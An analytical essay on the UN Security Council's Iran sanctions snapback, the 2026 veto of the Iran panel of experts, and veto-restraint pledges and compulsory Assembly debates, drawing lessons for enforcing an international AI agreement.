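The clause was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption, when resolution 2231 would lapse and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda. The only exception, under paragraph 9, was if the sanctions had already come back.

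A participant also could not restore only some of the sanctions, such as the arms ban, and leave the rest suspended. Iran put on record that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its side of the deal, so a government that used the penalty would probably destroy the agreement it was trying to enforce.

The drafters also reversed the default on a smaller matter, the sale of nuclear goods to Iran. When a country proposed a sale, a commission of the deal's participants made a recommendation, which took effect unless the Council rejected it within five working days. The drafters did not give the same protection to the bodies that would have to run the old sanctions if those sanctions returned. Resolution 1929, one of the six, had set up a panel of experts for an initial period of only one year.

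### The American attempt in 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and put its own sanctions back on Iran, which then began to exceed the deal's limits. In August 2020 the United States proposed extending the UN arms embargo on Iran, which was due to expire that October, but only the Dominican Republic joined it in voting for the draft. The United States then notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance, arguing that it could do so because resolution 2231 still named it as a participant.

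Thirteen of the other fourteen members rejected this claim because, as Security Council Report explains, they thought a country that had left the deal could not use its penalty clause. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, cited a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice that a party which does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them. The Council's president declined to put a draft to the vote, and the UN Secretariat took no steps to restore the sanctions. Washington still announced in September that the sanctions had been restored. Almost nobody applied them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

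The American reading had some basis in the text, since paragraph 10 lists the United States by name and the resolution does not say how a state stops being a participant. But even an automatic penalty depends on other governments accepting that a state with the right to trigger it has done so, and in 2020 even close American allies did not accept this.

### The European trigger

The three European governments were slow to use the clause. They opened the deal's dispute process against Iran in January 2020 and then suspended it. By August 2025 Iran held more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the agreed limit, and had enriched several hundred kilograms to 60% purity. The deal capped enrichment at 3.67%, and weapons-grade uranium is around 90%.

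They finally acted on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause would expire. They also wanted to finish before October, when Russia would take over the Council presidency and could refuse to put a draft to the vote. A refusal should not have mattered legally, because the sanctions return whenever the Council adopts nothing, but it would have given the objectors another argument.

Before sending the notification, the Europeans had offered to extend resolution 2231 for a while if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The 30-day deadline produced some movement. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections, though it set no deadlines for Iran. When the Council held its last vote on 26 September, inspectors were visiting an Iranian site that had escaped the bombing that June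 (Amiri, Liechtenstein and Lederer, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects Russia and China's resolution to delay sanctions*), but the Europeans did not think this progress was enough.

South Korea, the Council's president that month, submitted a draft because the clause required it to. Its single operative paragraph would have kept the sanctions terminated. The draft failed on 19 September, when Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. South Korea said it abstained to encourage diplomacy.

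A week later Russia and China proposed to extend resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. Every member voted as before, so this draft also failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records that Slovenia, one of the nine, told the Council an extension should come with precise conditions.

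These votes give a rough idea of what the clause changed. If the nine opponents of sanctions relief had proposed new sanctions in the ordinary way, Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed them. The United States was ready to veto the relief draft if it reached nine votes, but did not need to.

The sanctions returned at 00:00 Greenwich Mean Time on 28 September, when it was still the evening of 27 September in New York, so accounts differ on the date. They ban Iran from enriching uranium, restrict arms sales, finance and shipping, and freeze the assets of people and companies linked to its nuclear and missile programmes. The European Union restored its matching measures on 29 September.

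### Whether the sanctions exist

Russia and China say none of this had any legal effect. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," Russia's representative told the Council after the vote on 26 September.

They argue that the Europeans had no right to start the process, because they had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their own commitments to Iran. Iran adds that the three governments were therefore no longer participants in the deal. China also objects that the Council never reached a consensus on whether the Europeans could use the clause. If the notification was invalid, the Council never restored the sanctions, and resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. On this view, the Council no longer has an Iranian nuclear issue to discuss.

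The Europeans reply that the clause requires only a notification from a participant state that believes Iran is in significant non-performance. Unlike the United States, they had never left the deal. Once the 30 days passed without a resolution, the sanctions returned automatically, and under paragraph 9 their return cancelled the October expiry. France also points out that the Council held a clear vote on 19 September and rejected sanctions relief.

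The text mostly supports the Europeans. China's point about consensus is the weakest of the objections, because if the Council had to agree before anyone could use the clause, every permanent member would get back the veto that the clause took away. Paragraph 12 also supports the Europeans' position, because it ends the expiry provision once the sanctions return.

Russia has a better case on the dispute procedure. The deal describes notifying the Council as the step that follows when that procedure fails, and the Europeans had suspended theirs in 2020. But resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to settle issues that way and does not make it a condition of notification. The complaint about broken European promises has some moral force, because Iran got much less trade than it expected after the American withdrawal, and the European governments kept some of their own sanctions after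 October 2023, citing Iran's violations. But the clause does not require the notifying state to have kept its own promises, and such a requirement would have let Iran contest almost any notification.

Resolution 2231 did not name a court or an official to rule on such a dispute, so in practice the outcome depended on how others acted. South Korea submitted the draft and held the vote. The Secretariat then told governments that the old resolutions were back in force, restored the sanctions committee's website and list, and tried to recruit its experts. None of this had happened in 2020. Russia evidently thinks these steps mattered. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, it accused the Secretariat at a Council meeting in July 2026 of violating Article 100 of the Charter, which requires UN staff to be independent of governments.

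### A committee that two of its members do not recognise

Before the vote of 19 September, some analysts expected Russia and China to challenge the sanctions committee and its panel of experts and to delay the choice of a chair. Russia and China did all of this, which paralysed the committee and left the Council's other committees without chairs too.

The dispute also disrupted the Council's timetable. Each month's president draws up a programme of work, which members adopt by agreement. According to Security Council Report, Russia and China blocked the entire programme in March and June 2026 because it included a briefing on the Iran committee. The United States, as president in March, circulated an informal plan instead and took over the functions of the missing chair. The meeting went ahead after a procedural vote. Russia challenged another meeting on Iran in July and lost by the same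 margin.

But the majority could get only a meeting. The committee itself did not meet between September 2025 and early June 2026. Massoud (2026) reports in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that by August the Council had gone a record eight months without agreeing on its committee chairs. The Iran committee still had no chair on 10 September, when Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said Moscow would not allow sanctions on Iran "under any circumstances", The National reported.

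The committee has received thirteen requests for exemptions from the asset freeze. This suggests that at least some governments are treating the sanctions as in force, since they would not need an exemption otherwise. Each time, China and Russia wrote that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound.

The United States alleges that Russia has acted on that view. According to an editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, an American diplomat told the Council that Russia had repeatedly acquired short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and had supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. The diplomat said both breached the restored resolutions. A panel of experts could have examined shipping records or recovered weapons and published what it found. Without a panel, the Council has only the claims of the United States, which was bombing Iran a few weeks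 later.

Russia and China did let the Council condemn Iran's attacks on Gulf countries and Jordan, which Iran had made in response to American and Israeli strikes. Both abstained on 11 March 2026, and the resolution passed by 13 votes to none. Bahrain had presented it for the Gulf states and Jordan, and 135 countries co-sponsored it. The next day Russia and China voted against even discussing the sanctions committee. They seem to have been less willing to oppose the Gulf states, with so many countries behind them, than to oppose the West on sanctions they had already declared void.

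### The IAEA's separate case

The snapback enforced the 2015 deal. Meanwhile, the IAEA was pursuing a much slower case against Iran under an older obligation, the safeguards agreement required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| Date | What the Board of Governors did | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in noncompliance but put off the referral | 19 | 3 | 11 |
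| 20 November 2025 | Demanded full compliance and information on enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Recalled the finding and demanded access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Referred Iran to the Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The first count comes from UN Geneva (2025), the second from the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the third from the IAEA (2026), and the last from Murphy's Reuters report, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Board also met in September 2025 and March 2026 without making a referral.

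The June 2025 finding concerned uranium traces at places Iran had never declared, which the agency had spent more than six years trying to explain. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the finding, and the United States soon joined. Iran's parliament then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites.

The UK government's text of the sponsors' statement and Murphy's report both date the noncompliance finding to June 2025. An October 2026 article by the Arms Control Association dates it to June 2026, a year after the strikes, and attributes it to Iran's refusal of access. This appears to be a mistake, since the Board's June 2026 resolution only recalled the earlier finding.

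The IAEA Board made its finding before the first bomb fell, so the bombing cannot explain the uranium traces or Iran's failure to account for them. Iran still blames the bombing for its conduct. In November 2026 its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the Board that holding Iran responsible for the disruption of inspections reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. Najafi has a point about the bombed sites, which he says inspectors cannot safely enter.

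Diplomacy probably helps explain the delays, in addition to the sponsors' wish to give Iran more time. In June 2026 the Board again stopped short of a referral, a week before the United States and Iran signed a memorandum agreeing to negotiate over Iran's enriched uranium. By September those talks had stalled, and Iran had given inspectors no access to any nuclear facility since the June meeting. Support on the Board grew from 19 votes to 23 over the fifteen months, mostly because fewer members abstained, while Russia and China voted no throughout.

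The referral changed little in practice. Normally a referral comes first and sanctions may follow, but here the sanctions had been back for almost a year. The Council was already receiving the Director General's reports on Iran, and the resolution's sponsors said it served "one narrow purpose", to fulfil the Board's duty under the Statute.

The referral may have some value as a fallback. The Russian and Chinese argument that the Council closed the Iranian issue in October 2025 depends on the terms of resolution 2231, whereas the referral was made under the IAEA Statute. The Council could therefore take up the finding as a new case even if the snapback had failed. Russia, China and Iran have also rejected this route, saying in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis". Russia and China could also veto any new sanctions.

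### The veto of September 2026

Eight days after the referral, the Council voted on a United States draft to keep the panel of experts for another year. The snapback had revived resolution 1929 along with the panel's one-year term, which was due to end on 26 September 2026. Eleven members voted in favour of the draft, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it.

The panel had never started work because the committee never approved the members the UN Secretary-General proposed, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Ending the panel still made a difference, because before the veto, investigations could begin once Russia and China stopped objecting to the eight proposed members. Reviving the panel now takes a new Council resolution.

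Nebenzia said the draft had no legal basis because the snapback was illegal, and that Russia and China had urged Washington not to force a vote. The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, replied that the two countries were hiding their dealings with Iran, which the experts "would have shined the light" on. Both explanations could be true. Russia has held the same legal position since before the sanctions returned, and it would benefit if nobody investigated its arms trade with Iran.

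The sponsors gained little from the vote beyond a public record and a compulsory debate in the General Assembly, held on 1 October. They have since looked for ways around the veto. France said it would study how to enforce the sanctions, and the Associated Press mentioned one possibility, a monitoring team outside the Council like the one that replaced the North Korea panel. By the day of the Assembly debate, the United States was pushing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

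Washington also said it would focus on getting the committee a chair and updating the sanctions list, according to Anadolu Agency. Both steps need Russian and Chinese consent. The committee itself should survive because, unlike the panel, it has no fixed term.

### What the clause achieved

The snapback worked as its drafters intended. Russia and China had vetoes and made every argument they could find, but the sanctions still came back. Most Council members treat the sanctions as binding law. The National (2025) reported that Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, expected them to add "a multilateral layer" to American pressure on Iran.

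The economic effect of the UN sanctions is much harder to judge. American sanctions had already severely damaged Iran's economy, and experts quoted by RFE/RL (2025) expected the UN measures to weaken the currency further. But from February 2026 Iran was at war with the United States and Israel, and by June the US was blockading its ports. Nobody could now separate the effect of the UN sanctions from that of the American sanctions, the war and the blockade.

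The snapback clause did not bring Iran back into compliance, and the threat of sanctions seems to have worked better than the sanctions themselves. The clause's clearest success came before the sanctions returned, when Iran signed the Cairo agreement under the pressure of the deadline. Iran had warned that it would end the agreement if the sanctions came back, and it formally cancelled it after the Board's resolution that November. By July 2026 the IAEA had lost track of activity at all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities, though the bombing explains much of this.

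The restored sanctions also give France, the United Kingdom and the United States leverage, since each can veto their removal. But that leverage is weaker than it would have been in 2015, because China, a major buyer of Iranian oil, already says the sanctions don't exist. A resolution lifting them would therefore change little in China's trade with Iran.

The three European governments waited more than five years after opening the dispute process to trigger the snapback. For much of that time they hoped to rescue the deal, which the snapback would have ended. Ford had expected automatic penalties to shift the political struggle to the IAEA Board. With the snapback, the struggle moved to the three European governments, which hesitated for much the same reasons. A clause that let them restore the arms ban first and other measures later might have been easier to use.

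The main lesson for an AI agreement is probably that an automatic penalty needs administration that no single member can block. Resolution 2231 removed the veto from the decision to restore sanctions but left it, or the need for consensus, in place for almost everything that followed. An AI agreement could set up a monitoring panel with no end date, let the Secretary-General appoint its members without the committee's approval, and name a default chair. It could also specify who decides whether a notification is valid. Resolution 2231 did not, and Russia and China based their entire case on that gap.

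The permanent members would have to accept all this at the start, and they have now seen how a snapback works against a partner they want to protect. Even in 2015, the Council stated in resolution 2231 that the deal's provisions set no precedent for any other state. Better drafting also would not stop a permanent member from refusing to apply the penalty. If China declared an automatic chip ban void and kept supplying the violator, an independent panel could document the shipments, but the Council would have no way to stop them.

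## Whether veto-restraint pledges and compulsory debates change voting

The snapback removed the veto from one decision about Iran. Reformers have also tried two milder methods, pledges not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocities and compulsory debates in the General Assembly. Both leave the veto intact and rely on embarrassment to discourage its use.

The veto-restraint pledges cover only atrocities, so they would not apply to a hidden reactor or computing cluster. The compulsory debates follow vetoes on any subject, including a veto that protected a state accused of breaking an AI agreement.

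### A French idea after Kosovo

In November 1999, months after NATO's unauthorised bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, planners in the French foreign ministry wrote memos urging their minister to open a discussion among the five permanent members about using the veto responsibly. Jeangène Vilmer (2018) recounts this history in *The Responsibility Not to Veto*, drawing on the ministry's archives and his perspective as an insider who helped write the later French proposal.

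The planners wanted France and the United Kingdom to issue a joint political declaration that would leave the Charter unchanged. According to Jeangène Vilmer, France wants to make improper vetoes politically damaging and to show that it is not obstructing the Council, and an agreement among the five permanent members has never been its main goal.

The British government was not convinced, but Hubert Védrine, the French foreign minister, took up the idea in a newspaper article in March 2000 and pressed it on an international commission that Canada had set up to study humanitarian intervention. The commission's report of December 2001 asked the permanent members not to veto military action to protect civilians unless their own "vital state interests" were involved. World leaders considered similar language for their 2005 summit declaration but dropped it after the United States, Russia and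 China objected.

The war in Syria revived the proposal. In February 2012 Russia and China vetoed a draft that the other thirteen Council members supported. That May, five small states led a push for an Assembly resolution asking permanent members to explain their vetoes and not to use them to block action against atrocities. The permanent members opposed it, and the UN's chief lawyer advised that it would need a two-thirds majority, so the five withdrew it. Four months later France publicly proposed its own code of conduct. Jeangène Vilmer links the two events, saying that Paris did not want the Assembly to take the lead on a power that only five countries hold.

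France then asked Mexico to co-sponsor a short declaration that any UN member could sign. The two countries presented it on 30 September 2015 with 78 signatures.

### What the signatories promised

France and Mexico's *Political statement on the suspension of the veto* is weaker than its reputation suggests. It covers genocide, crimes against humanity and "war crimes on a large scale". Its signatories only "welcome and support" a French proposal for "a collective and voluntary agreement among the permanent members" not to use the veto in such cases, and the five permanent members have never made that agreement.

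A government without a veto gives up nothing by signing, which helps explain why so many have. Eleven African states joined at a summit in Kenya in May 2026, bringing the total to 118, according to Yeni Şafak's *11 African nations join France-Mexico push to curb UN veto* (2026). By July the Mexican government counted 120 (Saldaña, *Mexico and France Agree to Insist on Initiative to Limit the Veto*, 2026), which is over 60% of the UN's members. But France was the only permanent member to have signed in 2015, and it still was in March 2026, according to Security Council Report.

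The declaration also does not settle who decides that a mass atrocity is taking place. French officials tried several answers over the years:

- The 1999 memos suggested the Council itself or the UN's human rights bodies.
- In October 2013 Laurent Fabius, then foreign minister, proposed that the Secretary-General should decide if at least fifty states asked for a ruling.
- A confidential draft that France circulated among the five in 2015 required those fifty states to come from different regions and gave a role to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights.

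The public text includes none of this. Vitaly Churkin, then Russia's ambassador, argued that a finding of mass atrocities could become a political tool and asked who would have the power to make one, according to JusticeInfo's *Veto under fire as UN turns 70*. The question was a good one, even though Russia was protecting Syria and had reason to raise difficulties. The Secretary-General is a particularly awkward choice to make the finding, because any permanent member can veto a second term.

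The French drafts also contained an exception for vital national interests. A permanent member that relied on it would have to explain itself in public and, under the 2015 draft, propose a credible alternative. Human rights groups disliked the exception, and it would probably leave little of the pledge, because permanent members tend to use the veto where they think an important interest is at stake. The Elders, a group of former leaders then chaired by Kofi Annan, instead saw national interest as a reason to hold back the veto.

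### Where the five stand

| Permanent member | French-Mexican declaration | Code of Conduct (2015) | Sponsored resolution 76/262 | Most recent veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | December 1989 |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes | December 1989 |
| United States | No | No | Yes | September 2025 |
| China | No | No | No | September 2026 |
| Russia | No | No | No | October 2026 |

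Russia has been the most hostile to limiting the veto. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, wrote in August 2015 that ideas of scrapping or limiting it "have no future". Jeangène Vilmer thinks Russia is the least likely of the five permanent members to change its mind, because it lacks China's economic power and rarely has enough allies on the Council to defeat a draft by ordinary votes. China insists that the Council should judge each case separately and that all five must agree to any restraint, and it knows France cannot get that agreement.

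The United States does not want to weaken the veto, which it has used mainly to protect Israel. The Obama administration was divided over France's proposal to restrain veto use. Samantha Power, the UN ambassador, seemed a natural ally for France, but Susan Rice, the national security adviser, apparently opposed the proposal, though she had supported it before joining the government. The United Kingdom supports it in principle but doubts that it can work in practice. Jeangène Vilmer suspects that the British government uses American reluctance as an excuse not to take a position.

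### The Code of Conduct

The United Kingdom instead signed a rival text, the Code of Conduct of the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency Group (ACT). ACT is a coalition of small and medium-sized states that took over the work of the five small states in 2013. The code commits signatories "not to vote against a credible draft resolution" on timely and decisive action to end or prevent genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes.

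Unlike the French-Mexican declaration, the Code is a promise by each signatory about its own votes. It applies to every country that sits on the Council now or might later, which makes sense because seven elected members can also defeat a draft by withholding their votes. It has no exception for vital interests and no formal trigger. ACT Group's *Explanatory Note on a Code of Conduct regarding Security Council action* (2015) leaves each signatory to assess the situation for itself, but adds that the Secretary-General's assessment "would carry great weight". JusticeInfo's report that the Code leaves the decision to the Secretary-General therefore overstates his role.

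Britain asked for the word "credible," which left it room to vote no because governments can disagree about what is credible. The word also reassured France, which had worried that signing might count as a legally binding restriction on its veto. President François Hollande had already gone further, telling the Assembly in September 2015 that France would "never" use its veto in cases of mass atrocities. French officials later preferred to describe his promise in the Code's narrower wording.

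The Code had 107 supporters by December 2015, when Liechtenstein (2015) sent it to the Secretary-General for circulation. ACT Group's *List of Supporters of the Code of Conduct regarding Security Council action* (2024) had 130 names in January 2024, and the total barely changed over the next two years. France and the United Kingdom are the only permanent members on the list.

The absence of British and French vetoes since 2015 is almost no evidence about whether the Code works, because both countries had stopped using the veto long before. They last cast one on 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking condemnation of its invasion of Panama. When the British representative announced support for the Code, in the UK government's *I'm proud to say that the United Kingdom is signing up*, he noted with pride that Britain had not used its veto for over 25 years.

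The Code also covers votes against a draft that are not vetoes, and the word "credible" has probably mattered there. In October 2023, France and the United Kingdom voted against a Russian draft calling for a humanitarian ceasefire in Gaza. The draft got only five votes in support, so the French and British votes were not vetoes. Whether the two countries broke the Code depends on whether the draft was credible, which the Code leaves them to decide.

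### Resolution 76/262

The second method, compulsory debate, needed no permanent member's consent. Liechtenstein and a few other states had been working on it for about three years, with a long break during the pandemic. *Introductory Note to G.A. Res. 76/262*, by Arrocha Olabuenaga, a lawyer at Mexico's UN mission, names two vetoes that sped up the work. In December 2021 Russia blocked a draft on climate change and security that 113 countries had co-sponsored, and in February 2022 it blocked one on its invasion of Ukraine.

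The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 April 2022. The text, UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022), has five operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly's president must call a formal meeting within ten working days of a veto, to debate the situation that the vetoed draft was about. The duty falls away if the Assembly meets in an emergency special session on the same situation.
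2. The permanent member that cast the veto gets to speak first.
3. The Assembly invites the Council to send it a special report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate.
4. "Use of the veto" becomes a standing item on the Assembly's agenda.
5. Until that item took effect in the autumn of 2022, the president would hold the debates under an existing one.

An emergency special session is a procedure from 1950 that lets the Assembly meet at short notice and recommend action when the Council is deadlocked. The exception in the first paragraph keeps the Assembly from holding two meetings on the same war.

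The resolution does not let the Assembly override a veto. It does not require the permanent member to explain its veto or even attend the debate, although in 2012 the five small states had wanted a written explanation. The Council can decline the invitation to report, and the Assembly can end the debate without deciding anything.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the 83 sponsors. Security Council Report offers some plausible reasons for their support. Russia had just invaded Ukraine, and a rule about vetoes would draw attention to Russia's. France and the United Kingdom had no recent vetoes to defend. The rule also exposed the United States to little that was new, because most American vetoes concern Israel and the Assembly could already reopen an emergency special session on that subject at any time.

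Liechtenstein bases its case for the resolution on Article 24 of the Charter, which says the Council acts on behalf of all UN members. If so, a veto stops all the members from acting, and they can reasonably ask why. In November 2024, Liechtenstein's delegate, speaking for a group of states, said the debates had made the Council more accountable and let the Assembly consider "our options to act" after a veto, according to the United Nations' *On Heels of Two Vetoes Cast in Security Council*.

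The resolution had critics from the start. IIEA's *Called to Account?*, from an Irish think tank, reports objections that it has no enforcement power and that it is superfluous, since permanent members often explain their votes in the Council anyway. Others feared that it would divide the UN further. Brazil's representative said in the same November debate that many of the meetings had served to amplify accusations. Russia wanted a "clear division of labour" that would keep the Assembly out of the Council's business. It has also argued that vetoes often result from sponsors who would rather make an opponent look bad than find a compromise.

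### The debates so far

United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, since updated) lists 20 occasions on which permanent members cast vetoes between the resolution's passage and the end of the Assembly's 80th session in September 2026. Fourteen led to a debate, and the Assembly dealt with the other six in emergency special sessions. Russia vetoed on twelve of the 20 occasions, four of them together with China, and the United States on eight.

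The resolution works as a procedure. The dates in the table show that the Assembly started every debate within the limit of ten working days. As of March 2026, every permanent member that had cast a veto had spoken, though none had to.

None of the fourteen debates produced a resolution. The Assembly did adopt resolutions in the emergency sessions, but those sessions rely on the 1950 procedure and would have been possible without the new rule. One of those resolutions, adopted in November 2022, recommended a register of war damage in Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up six months later.

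Two more debates followed in the autumn of 2026. The first, on 1 October, was about the veto that ended the panel of experts on Iran. China's representative, Sun Lei, said his country had voted no in order to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong", and blamed the deadlock on the United States' withdrawal from the nuclear deal and its strikes during negotiations. The European Union's representative defended the panel. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded that the debates "cannot substitute" for effective Council action and promised to send the Council a summary, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

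The second arose from Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco claims and largely controls. On 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft that favoured Morocco's plan for autonomy over other solutions and would have changed the name and direction of the UN mission there. The mission's mandate ran out the next day. The Assembly debated the veto on 10 and 11 November without getting through its list of speakers and scheduled a third day for 23 November, according to *La Asamblea General de la ONU reanuda mañana el debate* (Observer, 2026), published on a website that supports Sahrawi self-determination.

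Accounts differ on whether there was one veto that day or two. Western Sahara Resource Watch's *US and Russia veto competing Western Sahara resolutions, leaving MINURSO’s future uncertain* reports that the United States also vetoed a rival Russian text. But the Assembly debated only the Russian veto, which suggests that the Russian text received fewer than nine votes and so failed without a veto.

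Each side could also find support in the Western Sahara debate. The North Africa Post's *UN General Assembly Debate on Russian Veto Draws Broad Backing* (2026) presented it as a success for Morocco's plan, while García (2026), in *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias*, stressed how many delegations had insisted on self-determination. García also records a useful clarification from Latvia, which said that its vote for the American draft did not mean it recognised Moroccan sovereignty.

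The timing of the debates is a bigger weakness than the speeches. When a veto blocks a mandate's renewal, the mandate can lapse before the Assembly meets. The UN mission in Western Sahara lost its mandate ten days before the debate began, and the Iran panel's term ended five days before the debate on it. Even an Assembly willing to put pressure on the vetoing state would have met too late to save either mandate.

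### The nonproliferation vetoes

Four of the vetoes since April 2022 concerned weapons of mass destruction.

| Veto | What the draft would have done | Cast by | Assembly debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2022 | Tightened sanctions on North Korea | China and Russia | 8 and 10 June 2022 |
| 28 March 2024 | Kept the panel of experts on North Korea | Russia | 11 April 2024 |
| 24 April 2024 | Addressed weapons of mass destruction in outer space | Russia | 6 May 2024 |
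| 17 September 2026 | Kept the panel of experts on Iran | China and Russia | 1 October 2026 |

The United Nations University describes both draft resolutions on North Korea as renewals of the panel, but the 2022 draft responded to missile tests and would have added sanctions.

That veto came exactly one month after the Assembly adopted resolution 76/262, so the first debate was about North Korea. The Council sent a report beforehand, which Arrocha Olabuenaga calls "succinct". Seventy-nine delegations took part, most led by an ambassador. China and Russia spoke first, and North Korea also spoke. Costa Rica's representative said the Assembly was ending "the monologue" that had long characterised its relationship with the Council.

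Less than two years later, Russia ended the panel by using its veto against the same sanctions regime. It had already gone through one Assembly debate on North Korea and knew that another would follow, but that prospect did not stop it. This is a single case, but it is about as direct a test as the record offers.

China abstained on both of the 2024 drafts, more likely out of habit than to avoid a second round of criticism. Security Council Report found that China has often abstained where Russia vetoed alone, and it did so on the climate draft in December 2021, before debates became compulsory. In September 2026, China joined Russia in a veto again.

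### Whether voting changed

Vetoes have become more common since both reforms began. Security Council Report counts 30 vetoed drafts from 1990 to 2014, or 1.2 a year, and 37 from 2015 to 2024, or 3.7 a year. Fourteen of those 37 concerned Syria, whose war had prompted the pledges.

Vetoes were more frequent after the compulsory Assembly debates began in April 2022. Subtracting the vetoes in the United Nations University's table from Security Council Report's total leaves 21 vetoed drafts between January 2015 and April 2022, or just under three a year. From then until the end of October 2026 there were 23, or about five a year, counting two amendments on Ukraine separately.

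The increase does not show that the debates led to more vetoes. Ten of the first 20 occasions concerned Gaza or Palestinian membership of the UN, and nine of those ten were so closely tied to the war that began in October 2023 that a procedural rule is unlikely to explain them. The rate might have fallen if there had been no war, and it is equally possible that there would have been even more vetoes without the debates.

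No adequate comparison group exists for testing whether the debates or the pledges change voting. The resolution requiring debates took effect on the same day for all five permanent members and every subject. The vetoes exempted from a debate because of an emergency session are not a useful comparison, since they concerned Gaza and Ukraine, the most bitterly contested subjects, and the Assembly discussed them anyway. The pledges allow a comparison between signers and non-signers, but governments chose whether to sign, and the two permanent members that signed the Code were the two that had already stopped using the veto.

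The counts also leave out the changes that reformers might care about most. A permanent member that wants to avoid a debate can threaten a veto in private instead of casting one, and the threat would not appear in the table or be noticed by the Assembly. Sponsors, by contrast, may force more votes they expect to lose, because a guaranteed public debate gives them another reason to do so.

Repeated vetoes on one subject are somewhat better evidence, because the permanent member had already been through a debate when it cast the later ones. Russia vetoed cross-border aid to Syria in July 2022, faced a General Assembly debate, and vetoed it again in July 2023. The United States repeatedly vetoed drafts on Gaza despite debates, emergency sessions and large majorities against it. If embarrassment in the Assembly has any effect on these governments, it is too small to outweigh the interests they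 wanted to protect.

The 2022 aid veto also shows how hard it is to credit the Assembly with changing minds. The Council agreed on a shorter extension within days of the veto, before the Assembly had met. In the later Assembly debate, Denmark suggested that united pressure from the Council's ten elected members may have helped.

A permanent member used to explain a veto to the other fourteen members of the Security Council. In the debates, it now explains its veto to the General Assembly's 193 member states, any of which can answer. *General Assembly debates Security Council's rising veto use* (Global Issues, 2024) reports that an American diplomat called the resolution requiring the debates "an important innovation" in April 2024 and said his government had used them to explain its positions. The Council's elected members used a debate in March 2024 to deliver their first joint statement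 in the Assembly.

The reasons states give for their vetoes seem much the same as before. When China explained its Iran veto in the Assembly, it only repeated grievances it had already raised elsewhere. A requirement to propose an alternative, as in the 2015 French draft, might have produced something more useful, because it is harder to meet by listing the other side's faults.

Scholars have mostly argued about what the debates ought to do. Ian Johnstone, whom Security Council Report quotes, thinks regular public scrutiny leads governments to consider the people their decisions affect. Arrocha Olabuenaga, a supporter, wrote that the political consequences were "still to be fully assessed". No study appears to have isolated an effect on votes, which would be difficult with about two dozen vetoes and no comparison group.

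Supporters accept that debate alone is not enough and have proposed further steps. Some want a standing working group to prepare an Assembly resolution after each veto, though a UN official warned Security Council Report that this could just add bureaucracy. Since 2025 the Assembly has asked its president to include recommendations in the summaries of the debates. In March 2026 Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft defining who counts as a "party to a dispute" and so must abstain under Article 27(3), according to Security Council Report. The draft would not affect vetoes on sanctions.

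### Wording that would cover a nuclear or AI breach

Neither pledge would apply to a state that hid a reactor or a computing cluster. The pledges cover genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and a safeguards breach may have hurt nobody. The Code also covers preventing these crimes, so a government could argue that a secret bomb programme threatens mass killing. But a permanent member that wanted to protect the violator could answer, usually correctly, that no one had planned an atrocity.

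The legal argument behind the pledges would not apply to an AI agreement either. Some scholars, notably Jennifer Trahan, contend that a veto that shields atrocities already violates international law, because the ban on genocide and similar crimes binds every state in every circumstance. No comparable rule forbids a training run that exceeds an agreed limit, so the agreement's drafters would have to create one.

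A pledge written for the purpose might read like this:

> If the agreement's inspection board formally finds serious noncompliance, each permanent member will not vote against a draft resolution that responds to the finding and contains only measures listed in the annex. This applies even when the finding concerns the permanent member itself or a state it supports. It also applies to renewing those measures and to decisions in the committee that administers them.

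The first sentence would answer Churkin's question. An atrocity pledge has no designated court or inspectorate to determine whether its conditions are met, whereas an AI agreement with inspections would have a board that votes on this. Governments would still dispute the board's finding, as they did at the IAEA, but would no longer argue over who had the right to make it.

In the atrocity talks, the Americans and British feared that Russia or China could propose a weak "spoiler" resolution that only appeared to address a crisis and that no signatory could veto. There was also the opposite fear of a draft that went straight to military force. A closed list in the annex, for instance one limited to inspectors' access, a ban on chip exports and a panel of experts, would guard against both. It would also remove the need for the word "credible", which gives a signatory too easy a way out.

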